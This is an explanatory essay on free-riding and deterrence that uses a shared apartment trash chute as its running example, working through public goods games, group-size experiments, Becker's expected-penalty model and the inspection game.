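# Why rational-choice models predict free-riding when penalties for misusing a shared resource are not enforced

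## The shared trash chute as a game

Free-riding means benefiting from other people's effort without contributing any. It can arise wherever many people share a facility and each can leave its upkeep to the others. The usual examples are fishing grounds, forests and irrigation canals, but an apartment building's trash chute has much the same structure on a smaller scale. Residents drop bagged waste through a small door on each floor into a shaft that runs the height of the building, and it lands in a bin or compactor at the bottom. The chute works as long as people put in only what fits, but every household occasionally has something that doesn't, and usually nobody is around to see what they do with it.

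Building managers tend to respond to blockages by posting a sign that threatens a fine or by charging every household. Rational-choice models assume that each person picks the action that best serves their own goals, given what they expect others to do. These models predict that the threat of a fine will change little if the manager never identifies or fines anyone.

### How chutes go wrong, and who pays

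Misuse means using the shared facility in a way that saves the user effort but harms the group more than it helps the user. Compliance means following the rule, whether or not anyone checks. The most obvious misuse is forcing in something too big. *28 HDB projects could get new refuse chute doors to prevent dumping* (Liew, 2026) lists large cardboard boxes, curtain rods, mop handles, buckets and renovation debris among the common causes of blockages in Singapore's public housing. Other objects go in easily and jam later. *Towards a Cleaner & Healthier Neighbourhood* (2025), from Singapore's Housing and Development Board (HDB), warns that folded cartons, foam packing, curtains and pillows can expand inside the shaft. CooperatorNews' *Chutes and Ladders* reports that residents of New York buildings stuff in pizza boxes and throw dirty diapers and cat litter down unbagged.

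Other people never get as far as the chute. *Garbage goes in the chute, not on the floor and walls* (2010), a resident's post on an advice forum, describes neighbours in a six-floor New York co-op (a building whose residents own it jointly through shares) who opened the door of the garbage room and tossed their trash in, leaving it on the floor and walls. Nagarkatti, who writes about high-rise life in Chicago, blames locked chutes for nine in ten cases of trash on the floor. If that is roughly right, misuse can spread, because when one household puts a chute out of action, the others have nowhere to drop their bags.

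Misusing the chute typically saves a trip downstairs or a phone call, which is not always a trivial saving. Wong and Sheo, in *Chokes hamper automated waste systems in some HDB estates*, quote a resident of an older estate who thought elderly neighbours might not understand the notices, or might be unable to carry large items down to the collection point. Another resident told Liew that she takes her cartons to a bin on the ground floor, but the bin "is not always there".

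The damage can be far larger than the effort saved. Nagarkatti recounts that somebody at the Aqua tower in Chicago took apart a box spring and threw it down the chute. The chute was out of service for two weeks over Thanksgiving, and staff worked overtime collecting garbage floor by floor. Toronto Condo News (2020) reports that clearing and repairing a chute that blocks every week costs tens of thousands of dollars a year.

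Unless the manager knows who left the waste, all residents share the cost of removing it. Golding Homes' *2026 Leasehold Rent and Service Charges FAQs* (2026) says that the English housing association charges people who dump waste on its estates if it knows who they are, and otherwise recovers the removal cost through the service charge. Luton Borough Council spread the cost more widely. According to the Housing Ombudsman's *Luton Borough Council (202234460)*, a ruling on a resident's complaint, the council said that its waste management charge applied to all its maisonettes and blocks of flats and covered clearing rubbish from bin chutes as well as illegally dumped waste. The amount varied with the level of service.

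The first response to misuse is usually a notice. City of Kirkland's *Keep Our Complex Clean* includes a ready-made sign for apartment complexes, with the line "Violators will be prosecuted" below the disposal rules. Some landlords also set fines. Since November 2024, the New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA) has given a warning for a first violation, a $15 fine for a second within three months and a $25 fine for each one after that, with eviction proceedings as a last resort. These penalties apply only to residents whom somebody has seen and reported. The co-op in the 2010 forum post had both signs and a fine, but its resident wrote that the signs "have no effect". The board had found no way to catch anyone and had no budget for cameras.

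### The running example

Suppose that 100 households share one chute and that a resident has a box too large for it. Forcing the box down saves the resident $5 worth of effort but costs the building $60, which it recovers by charging every household, including the resident's, an equal share. The board has put up a sign threatening a $200 fine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | households sharing the chute | 100 |
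| b | effort that one misuse saves the misuser | $5 |
| c | cost of one misuse to the building | $60 |
| c/N | each household's share of that cost | $0.60 |
| F | fine on the sign | $200 |
| p | probability that the building identifies and charges a misuser | varies |

The values are invented but plausible. If a chute blocks weekly, the expense Toronto Condo News describes works out to several hundred dollars per blockage, well above $60. But not every carton causes a jam, so c is best read as the average cost per misuse. If one misuse in seven caused a $420 blockage, c would be $60.

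The fine in the game also has a real counterpart. Daily Hive's *B.C. homeowner ordered to cough up over $10K to strata for smoking* describes a condominium corporation in British Columbia that warned an owner she would be fined $200 each time she smoked where the bylaws forbade it. A tribunal upheld 36 of the fines, $7,200 in all. To enforce them, the corporation had sent her nine letters giving the date and time of each breach. A box found at the bottom of a shared chute doesn't show when it was dropped or, unless the address label is still on it, whose it was.

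Of these numbers, p is the hardest to know. Tan (2026), in *What our HDB rubbish chute says about us*, gives figures for a related offence, throwing litter from high-rise flats. In 2025 Singapore's National Environment Agency deployed about 2,200 surveillance cameras, recorded roughly 28,600 complaints and took action in about 350 cases, or about one for every 80 complaints. This ratio is only a loose guide to p, because several complaints may concern the same culprit and many acts draw no complaint. Tan also reports a catch rate of 30 per cent in a pilot programme with town councils, so concentrated effort can evidently catch a larger share of offenders. In a building with no camera and no one on watch, p may be practically zero.

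### Assumptions and vocabulary

Economists call a situation a game when what each person gets depends on other people's choices as well as their own. The players here are the 100 households. When a household has an awkward object to get rid of, it can either comply or misuse the chute. Its payoff is the effort it saves minus whatever it pays.

The standard rational-choice model adds three assumptions about the players. First, they care only about their own material gains, so they give no weight to a neighbour's inconvenience or their own guilt. Second, they know what a blockage costs and the true value of p, and they correctly predict what the others will do. Third, they meet only once, so nobody can respond to a neighbour's conduct later with a favour or a snub.

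Actual buildings do not fully fit any of these assumptions. A resident who does not know that a folded carton will spring open in the shaft is making a mistake, not calculating that misuse is worthwhile. Wong and Sheo report HDB's observation that blockages in newly fitted systems start to decline after six to nine months, as residents settle in and become familiar with them. Learning would explain that decline, but so would the end of renovation work, after which households have fewer planks and cartons to dispose of. HDB also names renovation contractors and movers among the people who block chutes. They are not players in the 100-household game, and those who live outside the building do not pay even a household's sixty-cent share of the $60.

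Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, made a more general objection in *Crowding out Citizenship* (Ostrom, 2000). She argued that the accepted theory treats people as helplessly trapped because it relies on a single model of rational behaviour, and that an adequate theory needs several types of individual, of whom the rational egoist is only one. The single model is still a useful starting point, because relaxing its assumptions one at a time shows which of them produced the result.

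A *dominant strategy* is an action that leaves a player better off than any alternative, whatever the other players do. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook unit, illustrates it with four farmers who can each contribute to an irrigation project. If none of the others contributes, one farmer, Kim, gets $0 by staying out and loses $2 by contributing. If all three contribute, she gets $24 by staying out and $22 by contributing. Staying out is her dominant strategy because it leaves her $2 better off in every case. If the others face the same payoffs, nobody contributes and all four get nothing, though each would have gotten $22 if all had contributed. In the chute example, misuse is dominant as long as no fine is imposed, because it saves the misuser $5 and costs them $0.60 however the other 99 households behave.

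A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. It need not be good for the people in it. When every player has a dominant strategy, it is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to play it. Equilibria can also exist without dominant strategies. Suppose residents reported misusers, but only in buildings where misuse was rare. A household would then do best to comply when the others complied and to misuse the chute when the others did, so widespread compliance and widespread misuse could each be an equilibrium.

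It is impractical to exclude anyone from a *public good*, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. A *common-pool resource* is also hard to exclude people from, but each person's use leaves less for others. The chute has features of both. A clean, working chute is a public good within the building, since every household benefits, including those that did nothing to keep it that way. The space inside the shaft is a common-pool resource, since a box wedged at the fourth floor blocks it for everybody above. A board could exclude people by fitting locks and issuing keys, but this is costly. Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States* that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments overharvest common-pool resources, but that simply letting them talk to one another reduces the overharvesting, contrary to the game-theoretic prediction.

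### What "a penalty" can mean

Talk of a penalty for misusing a shared resource runs together arrangements that put the money on different people.

One case is an individual fine that nobody collects. A misuser who owes $200 pays it only with probability p, which is zero when the board cannot tell who left the bag. The New York co-op with no way to catch anyone was in this position.

A repair bill spread over all households pays for the plumber and is not, strictly speaking, a penalty. Each misuse costs every household $0.60, including those that complied, and nobody announces the charge or finds anyone at fault.

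A group penalty is a charge that the board levies on every member because someone in the group broke the rule. The board chooses the amount, whereas a spread bill can only be as large as the damage. Habitat's *Can Boards Punish Many for the Crimes of a Few?* (2018) describes a co-op in Jackson Heights, Queens, whose board first set a $500 fine for anyone caught leaving garbage on the compactor-room floor. When the mess continued, the board announced that every shareholder on that floor of the building would pay $50 after each infraction. A lawyer quoted in the article thought the co-op's lease was very unlikely to authorise this.

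In CooperatorNews' *Q&A*, the Chicago lawyer Michael Kim advised a homeowner whose association had fined a whole street for dumped garbage. He said that if the culprit is unknown, the association ends up paying for the cleanup. He added that "fining" implies guilt, and that the association should not fine the street's homeowners unless its governing documents make them responsible for the cleanup.

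Some charges fall between a spread bill and a group penalty. The landlord in *Passing on Sanitation Fine* (2010) had four tenants and a $100 city ticket for trash put out on the wrong day. Charging each tenant $25 would recover a real expense, as a spread bill does. But the landlord had warned the tenants that this would happen if no one owned up, and hoped it would make them "self-police the trash better", which is the purpose of a group penalty.

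Managers can penalize a group without identifying the culprit, but they still have to impose the penalty. FOX 7 Austin's *Tenant threatened over several discarded cigarette butts that aren't hers* reports that the managers of a Texas apartment complex threatened to charge $50 for each cigarette butt found around one building and divide the total among its units. When the station asked, the office said it had not yet fined anybody.

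### The standard prediction

A household with an oversized box compares the $5 it would save with its $0.60 share of the repair plus the fine it expects to pay. If the board never identifies anyone, the expected fine is zero regardless of the posted fine, so the household forces the box down the chute. Every other household in the same position does the same. Universal misuse is then a Nash equilibrium, even though all 100 households would be better off if they all complied, and the sign does not change this. Threatening to charge everybody also fails if residents expect the board not to do it. The prediction assumes that households care only about their own money and effort, know that p is zero, and treat each occasion as the only one. It also assumes that the misuser's share of the damage is smaller than the effort saved, as it easily is in a building of 100 households.

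## How sharing the cost makes misuse pay

Rational-choice models predict free-riding because a person who misuses a shared resource gets all the benefit of the saved effort, while the neighbours pay for nearly all of the repair. This mismatch exists before any signs or fines are introduced.

### When misuse pays

With no fine to fear, a self-interested resident gains b from misusing the chute and pays c/N through the service charge. Misuse therefore pays whenever b is larger than c/N. For the building as a whole the saving is still b, but the cost is the full c, so misuse is wasteful whenever b is smaller than c. The trouble lies between the two thresholds, where

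c/N < b < c.

In the running example, this range is $0.60 to $60, which probably covers most of the trips downstairs that residents want to avoid. The resident with the $5 box gains $4.40, but the building as a whole loses $55, because it spends $60 to save one person $5 worth of effort. If all 100 households do this once, each saves $5 but pays $0.60 a hundred times, or $60, and ends up $55 worse off.

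Some misuse falls outside the range. A resident with a bad back might value the effort of carrying the box at $70, which is more than the $60 repair, though paying a porter $10 to fetch the box would be better still. The lower threshold, c/N, depends on how many households share the bill. Setting b equal to c/N gives N = c/b, which is 12 in the example. In a building of 10 households, each share would be $6, and even a purely selfish resident would carry the box down. In a building of 13 or more, that resident would force it.

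The net gain from misusing the chute does not depend on what the neighbours do. If k other households misuse it, a resident who complies pays kc/N for their misuse, while a resident who joins in saves b and pays (k + 1)c/N. The net gain from joining in is therefore b − c/N for any k.

| Other households that misuse the chute | Payoff from complying | Payoff from misusing | Gain from misusing |
|---|---|---|---|
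| 0 | $0.00 | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| 50 | −$30.00 | −$25.60 | $4.40 |
| 99 | −$59.40 | −$55.00 | $4.40 |

The neighbours' conduct greatly affects how well off the resident is, but it changes the payoffs from misuse and restraint by the same amount. Misuse is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning the resident does better by choosing it whatever the neighbours do.

The constant gain of $4.40 comes from assuming that every misuse adds another $60 to the bill. In practice, the added cost varies. Once the plumber has to come anyway, a second box may add almost nothing, and the gain from misuse rises towards the full $5. The added cost could also rise as boxes pile up, but in a building of 100, one more box would have to add over $500 to the bill to deter a selfish resident.

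### A bill for other people's mattresses

The Housing Ombudsman's *Abri Group Limited (202230579)* (2024) describes this arrangement in an English block of flats, with a communal bin store in place of a chute. Residents left furniture and other bulky items there, and Abri, the housing association that ran the block, paid contractors to remove them. Eight clearances between April 2021 and February 2023 cost between £232.20 and £986.40 each. Abri divided the cost among all the residents. The yearly charge for rubbish removal rose from £7.94 per resident in 2021–22 to £31.83 in 2022–23 and £76.14 in 2023–24.

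In November 2022 one leaseholder objected that he had dumped nothing and should not have to pay. Abri answered that it would keep charging the block unless he could show who had left the items. Its cameras covered the stairwells and front entrances but not the bin store. The Housing Ombudsman considered it appropriate to add the removal costs to the service charge, in line with Abri's policies. But it ordered Abri to pay the leaseholder £250 for failures in handling his concerns and complaint, and recommended that Abri take legal advice on whether charging everyone was reasonable and lawful.

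No resident could avoid much of the ninefold increase by not dumping, because the £76.14 covered everybody's rubbish. A resident who took a mattress to the recycling centre saved only their own share of one removal and still paid towards all the others. Abri wrote to every household twice in late 2022, but in June 2024 the leaseholder reported that people were still leaving furniture.

The timing of the charge may have weakened the incentive further. Abri billed in arrears, so residents paid for a clearance in the following financial year. The leaseholder said that people left bulky rubbish particularly when they were moving in or out. A household that leaves a sofa behind when it moves out may be gone before the bill arrives, and would then pay nothing towards the clearance.

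The case illustrates the argument but does not test it, because nobody compared the block with a similar one where dumpers paid for their own dumping. Outsiders may also have left some of the waste, although Abri thought most of it came from residents.

### The same problem in the laboratory

Economists study this conflict between private and shared interests with the public goods game. Each player receives some money, called an endowment, and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. A player's payoff is

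z − g + m × G,

where z is the endowment, g is the player's own contribution and G is the total of everyone's contributions. The remaining term, m, is the marginal per capita return: what a contributor personally gets back from each unit put in.

The game poses a dilemma when m is below 1 but N × m is above 1. For example, eight players might have €1.20 each and a marginal per capita return of 0.25. A player who contributes the whole €1.20 gets 30 cents back and so loses 90 cents, while the group as a whole receives €2.40. Everybody ends up with €2.40 if they all contribute everything, but with only €1.20 if nobody contributes anything. But contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, because it leaves a player 90 cents better off than contributing everything, whatever the others do.

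The chute fits the same formula. Treat the $5 of effort that a household could save as its endowment, and compliance as contributing it. Each act of compliance spares the building $60 and so spares every household $0.60. The marginal per capita return is $0.60 divided by $5, or 0.12. A household's payoff is then

5 − g + 0.12 × G − 60,

where g is either 0 or 5. The last term is what each household would pay if everyone misused the chute, and since it is the same whatever the household does, it has no bearing on the choice. With full compliance G is $500 and the payoff is zero. With none it is −$55, as before.

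In the usual experiment, players typically build something up by giving, whereas residents start with a working chute and can only refrain from breaking it. Players can also contribute part of their endowment, while a resident either forces a box down the chute or doesn't. Experimenters can remove both differences. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions. In some conditions the players' money started in the common fund, and in some they had to contribute all of it or none.

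### Samuelson, Olson and Hardin

Three works from the 1950s and 1960s gave this reasoning its standard form, though each had a different problem in view.

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) that the efficient amount of a public good is the one at which the last unit costs as much as everyone together would give up for it. For the chute, this means comparing the $5 of effort with the sum of all 100 benefits of $0.60, or $60, rather than with a single benefit. Samuelson argued that ordinary prices cannot produce the efficient amount, because each person does better by understating how much they want the good and letting the others pay.

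In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson extended the argument from public spending to voluntary groups such as trade unions and lobbies. He denied that people with a common interest will generally act on it. In a small group, one member may gain enough to supply the good alone, as in the building of 10 households, where carrying the box down is worth it for the carrier. A large group, he thought, needs either coercion or a separate benefit that only contributors receive. He concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest" (quoted in Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, *Public good provision by large groups*, 2019).

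In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders sharing a common-pool resource, a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the proceeds from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so each herder adds animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. The polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of treating the waste first, which is the condition b > c/N, where b is now the cost of treatment instead of the trip downstairs.

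Samuelson's problem is mainly a lack of information, since nobody has a reason to reveal what the good is worth to them. Hardin's herders could all know exactly what the pasture was worth and still destroy it. Hardin proposed private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as remedies. Olson allowed for rewards as well as coercion, and he made group size central to the theory. His claim about group size is the easiest of these ideas to test in a laboratory.

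### Do larger groups do worse?

Suppose the building grows from 10 households to 100 while a misused chute still costs $60 on average. Each household's share drops from $6 to $0.60, and the marginal per capita return drops from 1.2 to 0.12. If compliance then falls sharply, the cause could be the larger number of people or the smaller personal stake. Olson's argument does not separate these two causes, which is reasonable for many real groups but makes the claim hard to interpret.

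*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) separated the effect of group size from that of the marginal per capita return. The experiments used public goods games with groups of 4 and 10 and a return of either 0.30 or 0.75. A lower return led to more free-riding, and larger groups contributed less when their size reduced the return. When the return was held constant, Isaac and Walker found no evidence that larger groups contributed less. If anything, the groups of 10 contributed slightly more.

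Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the design from groups of 4 and 10 to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 new experiments with 1,908 students, who divided 50 tokens between a private and a group account in each of ten rounds. With a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, size made no discernible difference. In later rounds, the groups of 100 still contributed roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their tokens to the group account, although the standard model predicts no contributions.

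Most of these students earned extra course credit instead of cash, and each round lasted several days. This could have made them more generous, but the software lowered the recorded contributions by entering a zero for anyone who missed a round. In the groups of 100, these absences made up over a third of the decisions in later rounds. Isaac and colleagues also ran three cash sessions with groups of 40, each lasting an hour or two, and contributions there were even higher.

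These results are weaker evidence against Olson's claim than they appear, because holding the marginal per capita return constant introduces a confound. At a return of 0.30, a contributed token produces 1.2 tokens' worth of benefit for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100. Members of the larger group may be responding to this larger group benefit. An experimenter cannot change the size of the group while keeping both the personal return and the group's return fixed.

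A jammed box does the same $60 of damage however many households share the bill, so the relevant comparison for the growing building keeps the group's total return fixed. Isaac and colleagues provide two such comparisons. Groups of 4 with a return of 0.75 per member consistently contributed more than groups of 10 with a return of 0.30 per member, although a token was worth 3 to the whole group in both. Groups of 40 with a return of 0.75 per member and groups of 100 with a return of 0.30 per member contributed about equally.

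In later experiments, Weimann and his co-authors connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, the working paper behind their 2019 article, reports on 5,160 participants and marginal per capita returns as low as 0.02. The results below are sorted by what each contributed euro was worth to the whole group.

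| Value to the group of each €1 contributed | Group size and average share of endowment contributed |
|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20 players: 12.0%; 30 players: 10.3%; 60 players: 11.1% |
| €2.00 | 8 players: 26.9%; 100 players: 13.4% |
| €2.40 | 40 players: 19.0%; 60 players: 20.2% |
| €3.60 | 30 players: 25.6%; 60 players: 26.0% |

Contributions halved when groups grew from 8 players to 100, but barely changed when they grew from 20, 30 or 40 to 60. Olson seems to have been right that large groups do worse than small ones, at least when the same total benefit is shared among more people, but there is little sign that large groups get steadily worse as they grow. The evidence that large groups do worse is the weaker of the two, because it rests on one row of the table and one comparison from the 1994 experiments, and results varied a good deal among the eight-player groups.

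The rational-choice model predicts a change at a single point, where the marginal per capita return falls below 1, rather than a steady decline. For the chute, that happens at 12 households, and beyond that a selfish resident misuses it whether the building has 20 households or 2,000. In experiments, however, people contribute when the model predicts they will contribute nothing, and they respond to differences in the return that the model predicts will not affect them. With 100 players, Weimann and colleagues found that raising the return from 0.02 to 0.04 increased average contributions from 13.4 to 22.8 per cent.

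Their explanation is that people cooperate more readily when the mutual benefit is obvious. They measure this by how far the marginal per capita return exceeds 1/N, the level below which contributing isn't worthwhile even for the group. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 and groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 both exceed it by 0.01, and they contributed similar amounts. An older idea is that people consider how many others would have to join in for contributors to come out ahead. For the chute, eight others would have to comply, because nine acts of compliance, including the resident's own, save each household $5.40, just over the $5 of effort. The obviousness measure fitted the German data better in most of the statistical models, but both measures rank the treatments in much the same order, so the experiments don't show which way people were thinking.

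The treatment most like the chute had 40 players and the same return, 0.12. Players contributed 41.9 per cent of their endowments in the first round and 18.3 per cent in the tenth, a decline typical of these games. Other designs produce much higher contributions. Alsobay and colleagues report an average of 73 per cent in games without punishment, played in groups of 2 to 20, some of which could talk by text chat. These results make a prediction of universal misuse look too strong, even in a large building, although they are not forecasts of how many residents will carry their boxes downstairs.

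As Weimann and colleagues read Olson, cooperating in a large group is irrational even for altruists, because nobody will notice what one person contributes. This is persuasive if altruists care only about effects that somebody can perceive. But splitting a $60 loss among 100 households, at $0.60 each, makes it harder to notice without reducing the total, so a resident who gave a neighbour's money the same weight as their own would carry the box down.

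### Shared bills outside the laboratory

Restaurants can test the effect of shared costs more cleanly than most buildings can, because an experimenter can assign people to different ways of paying. If six diners split the bill equally, one who orders a 30-shekel dish pays only 5 shekels of its price. A selfish diner will order the dish if it is worth more than 5 shekels to them, even though it costs the table 30.

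Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004) tested this with real meals in *The inefficiency of splitting the bill*. According to Econlife's *tragedy of the commons and splitting the restaurant bill*, they seated strangers in groups of three men and three women. Four groups paid individually, four split the bill and two ate for free. The diners wrote down their orders without discussing them. According to My Money Blog's *Do You Spend More at Restaurants When Splitting The Bill?*, orders averaged 37 shekels for diners who paid individually, 51 for those who split the bill and 82 for those who ate for free.

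Splitting the bill raised spending by 38 per cent. Spending rose much further when the meal was free, even though splitting already took five sixths off the price of every dish. In a small follow-up, people who paid one sixth of their own bill and added nothing to the other diners' bills ordered about as much as the splitters had, which suggests that the splitters were not holding back out of consideration for the rest of the table. The experiment was small, with ten tables of strangers, and friends might treat each other better. But Gneezy and colleagues found that the diners ordered more when the bill was split even though they preferred to pay individually.

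Studies of household utilities test the same incentive in people's homes and over longer periods. In *Consequences of a price incentive on free riding and electric energy consumption*, Elinder, Escobar and Petré (2017) studied Swedish tenants whose rent had covered unlimited electricity and who then had to pay for what they used. Consumption fell by about a quarter. Under the old system, a tenant got the full benefit of leaving the heating on and paid almost none of the cost. The incentive to misuse a shared resource has the same form, although using a lot of electricity is not misuse in the way that jamming a chute is.

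An older American study of water use is a closer match to the chute, because it distinguishes between sharing a bill and paying one's own. The *National Multiple Family Submetering and Allocation Billing Program Study* (Mayer et al., 2004) compared apartment buildings that included water in the rent with buildings that billed residents for it. Residents whose apartments were metered separately used about 15 per cent less water than those whose rent covered it. Other buildings divided the total bill among the apartments by a formula, based for example on floor area or the number of occupants, and water use there was not detectably lower than when it was included in the rent.

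Landlords had chosen their own billing systems, so the buildings may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result is what the condition b > c/N predicts. In a building of 100 apartments, a resident who pays an equal share of the total pays one per cent of the cost of a longer shower, which is almost the same as paying nothing. Water use fell only where a household's bill depended on its own use. A water meter records that use automatically, whereas a board that wants to charge for a jammed box must first find out whose it was.

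## Why a fine that is never collected should not deter

A board that cannot meter use of the chute can still try to make residents bear the cost of their misuse by threatening a fine. In the rational-choice model, residents respond to the amount they expect to pay, which may be far less than the posted fine.

### The expected penalty

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The utility that someone expects from an offence is

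p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is their income, including whatever they gain from the offence, U(Y) is the utility they get from that income, p is the probability of having to pay and F is the fine.

People who are indifferent to risk care only about the average outcome, so to them the fine is worth its expected value, p × F. A resident who forces the box down the chute gains $4.40 after paying their share of the repair. The fine therefore deters misuse only if

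p × F > b − c/N = $4.40.

For a $200 fine to deter misuse, p has to exceed 2.2 per cent, or about one misuse in 45. If p is lower, the fine has to be larger.

| Probability of having to pay (p) | Fine needed to deter misuse |
|---|---|
| 10% | over $44 |
| 2.2% | over $200 |
| 1.25% | over $352 |
| 0.1% | over $4,400 |
| 0% | no fine is large enough |

The 1.25 per cent row corresponds to the one case in 80 from Tan's figures on high-rise litter. At that rate, the expected penalty for misusing the chute would be only $2.50. NYCHA would have to collect its $15 fine for 29 per cent of second violations to deter the same resident.

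Risk aversion changes these numbers only slightly. Someone with $2,000 to spare and logarithmic utility, a common way of modelling risk aversion, would be deterred at a p of about 2.1 per cent instead of 2.2. If p is zero, misuse carries no risk of paying the fine, so the fine should not deter even the most cautious resident.

Becker's model gives only limited support to the sign with a large fine and little enforcement. Catching offenders uses up resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against offenders who are indifferent to risk is to bring p close to zero and raise the fine enough to compensate. But p must stay above zero, and the required fine grows quickly as p falls. A board would struggle to collect $4,400 from a household over a cardboard box.

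Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo adapted the model to income tax in 1972. Their taxpayer resembles an investor dividing savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is safe because the tax on it is known. Unreported income escapes tax unless the authorities discover it, and then the taxpayer pays a penalty rate higher than the tax rate. If the probability of discovery times the penalty rate is below the tax rate, even a cautious taxpayer hides some income, though caution limits how much. With a tax rate of 30 per cent and a penalty rate of 60 per cent, the authorities would have to discover half of all hidden income to prevent this. They at least have a name on every tax return, whereas the building manager has only a box from which to identify the offender.

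### Would the manager carry out the threat?

So far p has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on whether the manager looks for the culprit. The manager decides that after the chute is blocked, when the $60 repair is unavoidable.

Suppose that reviewing camera footage and questioning residents costs $30 of staff time and identifies the culprit one time in ten. Each search then recovers an average of $20 in fines, for an average loss of $10. A manager who cares only about money calls the plumber and does not search. Residents can work this out before they decide what to do with their boxes. Reasoning this way, from the last decision back to the first, is called backward induction. It implies that the sign makes no difference because its threat is not credible. Once someone has broken the rule, carrying out the threat is not in the manager's interest.

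In this example, raising the fine above $300 could make the threat of a fine credible again, because a search would then pay for itself if the building kept the money and could collect it. A larger fine would not help if a search never identified anybody.

The costs in the example are invented, but the same problem occurs in practice. Dur and Vollaard (2018), in *Salience of Law Enforcement*, studied the Dutch city of Heerlen, which employed two full-time officers to find people who dumped household garbage beside the public containers. The officers visited the 56 supposedly messiest sites every working day and searched dumped bags for names and addresses. During the study they issued 26 to 31 fines a month at €90 each, a total of less than €2,800 a month, which is unlikely to cover two salaries.

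Heerlen enforced the rule anyway, presumably because it wanted clean streets more than the fines. A building's board might do the same if it valued a working chute enough, or if it expected one well-publicised fine to deter other residents. It could also make searching part of somebody's job, so that nobody has to decide after each blockage whether a search is worth the trouble. Backward induction predicts that the threat is empty only when the manager has no such reason to carry it out.

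### The inspection game

Managers can also check for misuse without waiting for a blockage, for example by standing near the chute when somebody is moving in. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which the resident chooses whether to misuse the chute and the manager chooses whether to check, each without knowing what the other will do.

Suppose an inspection costs the manager k = $30 and always catches a misuser. Each catch is worth R = $100 to the manager, perhaps in avoided trouble and the goodwill of other residents. Each cell lists the resident's payoff first.

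| | Manager inspects | Manager does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Resident misuses the chute | −$195.60, $70 | $4.40, $0 |
| Resident complies | $0, −$30 | $0, $0 |

No cell is a Nash equilibrium. If the manager always inspected, the resident would comply, and inspecting would waste $30. If the manager then stopped inspecting, the resident would misuse the chute, and inspecting would become worthwhile again.

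In the only equilibrium, which is a mixed one, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. If the resident misuses the chute with probability s, an inspection earns the manager 100s − 30 on average, which is zero when s is k/R, or 30 per cent. If the manager inspects with probability q, misuse earns the resident 4.40 − 200q on average, which is zero when q is 2.2 per cent. This is the same figure as before, but it now results from the manager's choices instead of being given from outside.

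Each side's behaviour thus depends on the other side's payoffs, which has odd consequences.

| Change to the game | Misuse | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.2% |
| Fine doubles to $400 | 30% | 1.1% |
| Inspection cost halves to $15 | 15% | 2.2% |
| Value of a catch rises to $150 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Value of a catch falls to $20 | 100% | 0% |

Doubling the fine halves inspection and leaves misuse unchanged. If misuse fell below 30 per cent, inspections would cost more than they were worth, so the manager would stop making them and residents would go back to forcing boxes down the chute. In the last row, a catch is worth less than an inspection costs, so the manager never inspects, even if everybody misuses the chute. As with the unenforced sign, changing the fine then has no effect.

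The political scientist George Tsebelis stated the general conclusion in the title of *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He reached the same result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two other models, one in which police and public are each unsure about the other and one in which they have more than two options.

The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold in a building. The first is that the manager adjusts inspections to the amount of misuse. The Heerlen officers made their rounds regardless of how much garbage people dumped, and with a fixed schedule like theirs, a larger fine does deter misuse, as in Becker's model. The second is that the value of a catch does not depend on the fine. If the manager's only reward were the fine, R would equal F, and raising the fine from $200 to $400 would reduce misuse from 15 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

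A board that hires an inspector may also be unable to tell how closely the inspector watches. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper, considers an authority that can count the offenders its agent catches but cannot observe the agent's effort or the amount of misbehaviour. A caretaker who reports three culprits may have watched closely in a building where few residents misbehave, or only occasionally in one where many do. When different levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can only get the agent to make the lowest of those efforts. Under these conditions, a higher expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

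### Experiments on inspection

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment with 196 participants (Rauhut, 2009, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*). Some could steal money from one another, and the others could pay to inspect them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the details. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half, with the order reversed for some groups.

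In equilibrium, the theft rate should have stayed at 50 per cent when the punishment rose, while inspections should have fallen from 83 to 20 per cent. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The heavier punishment affected theft more than it affected inspection.

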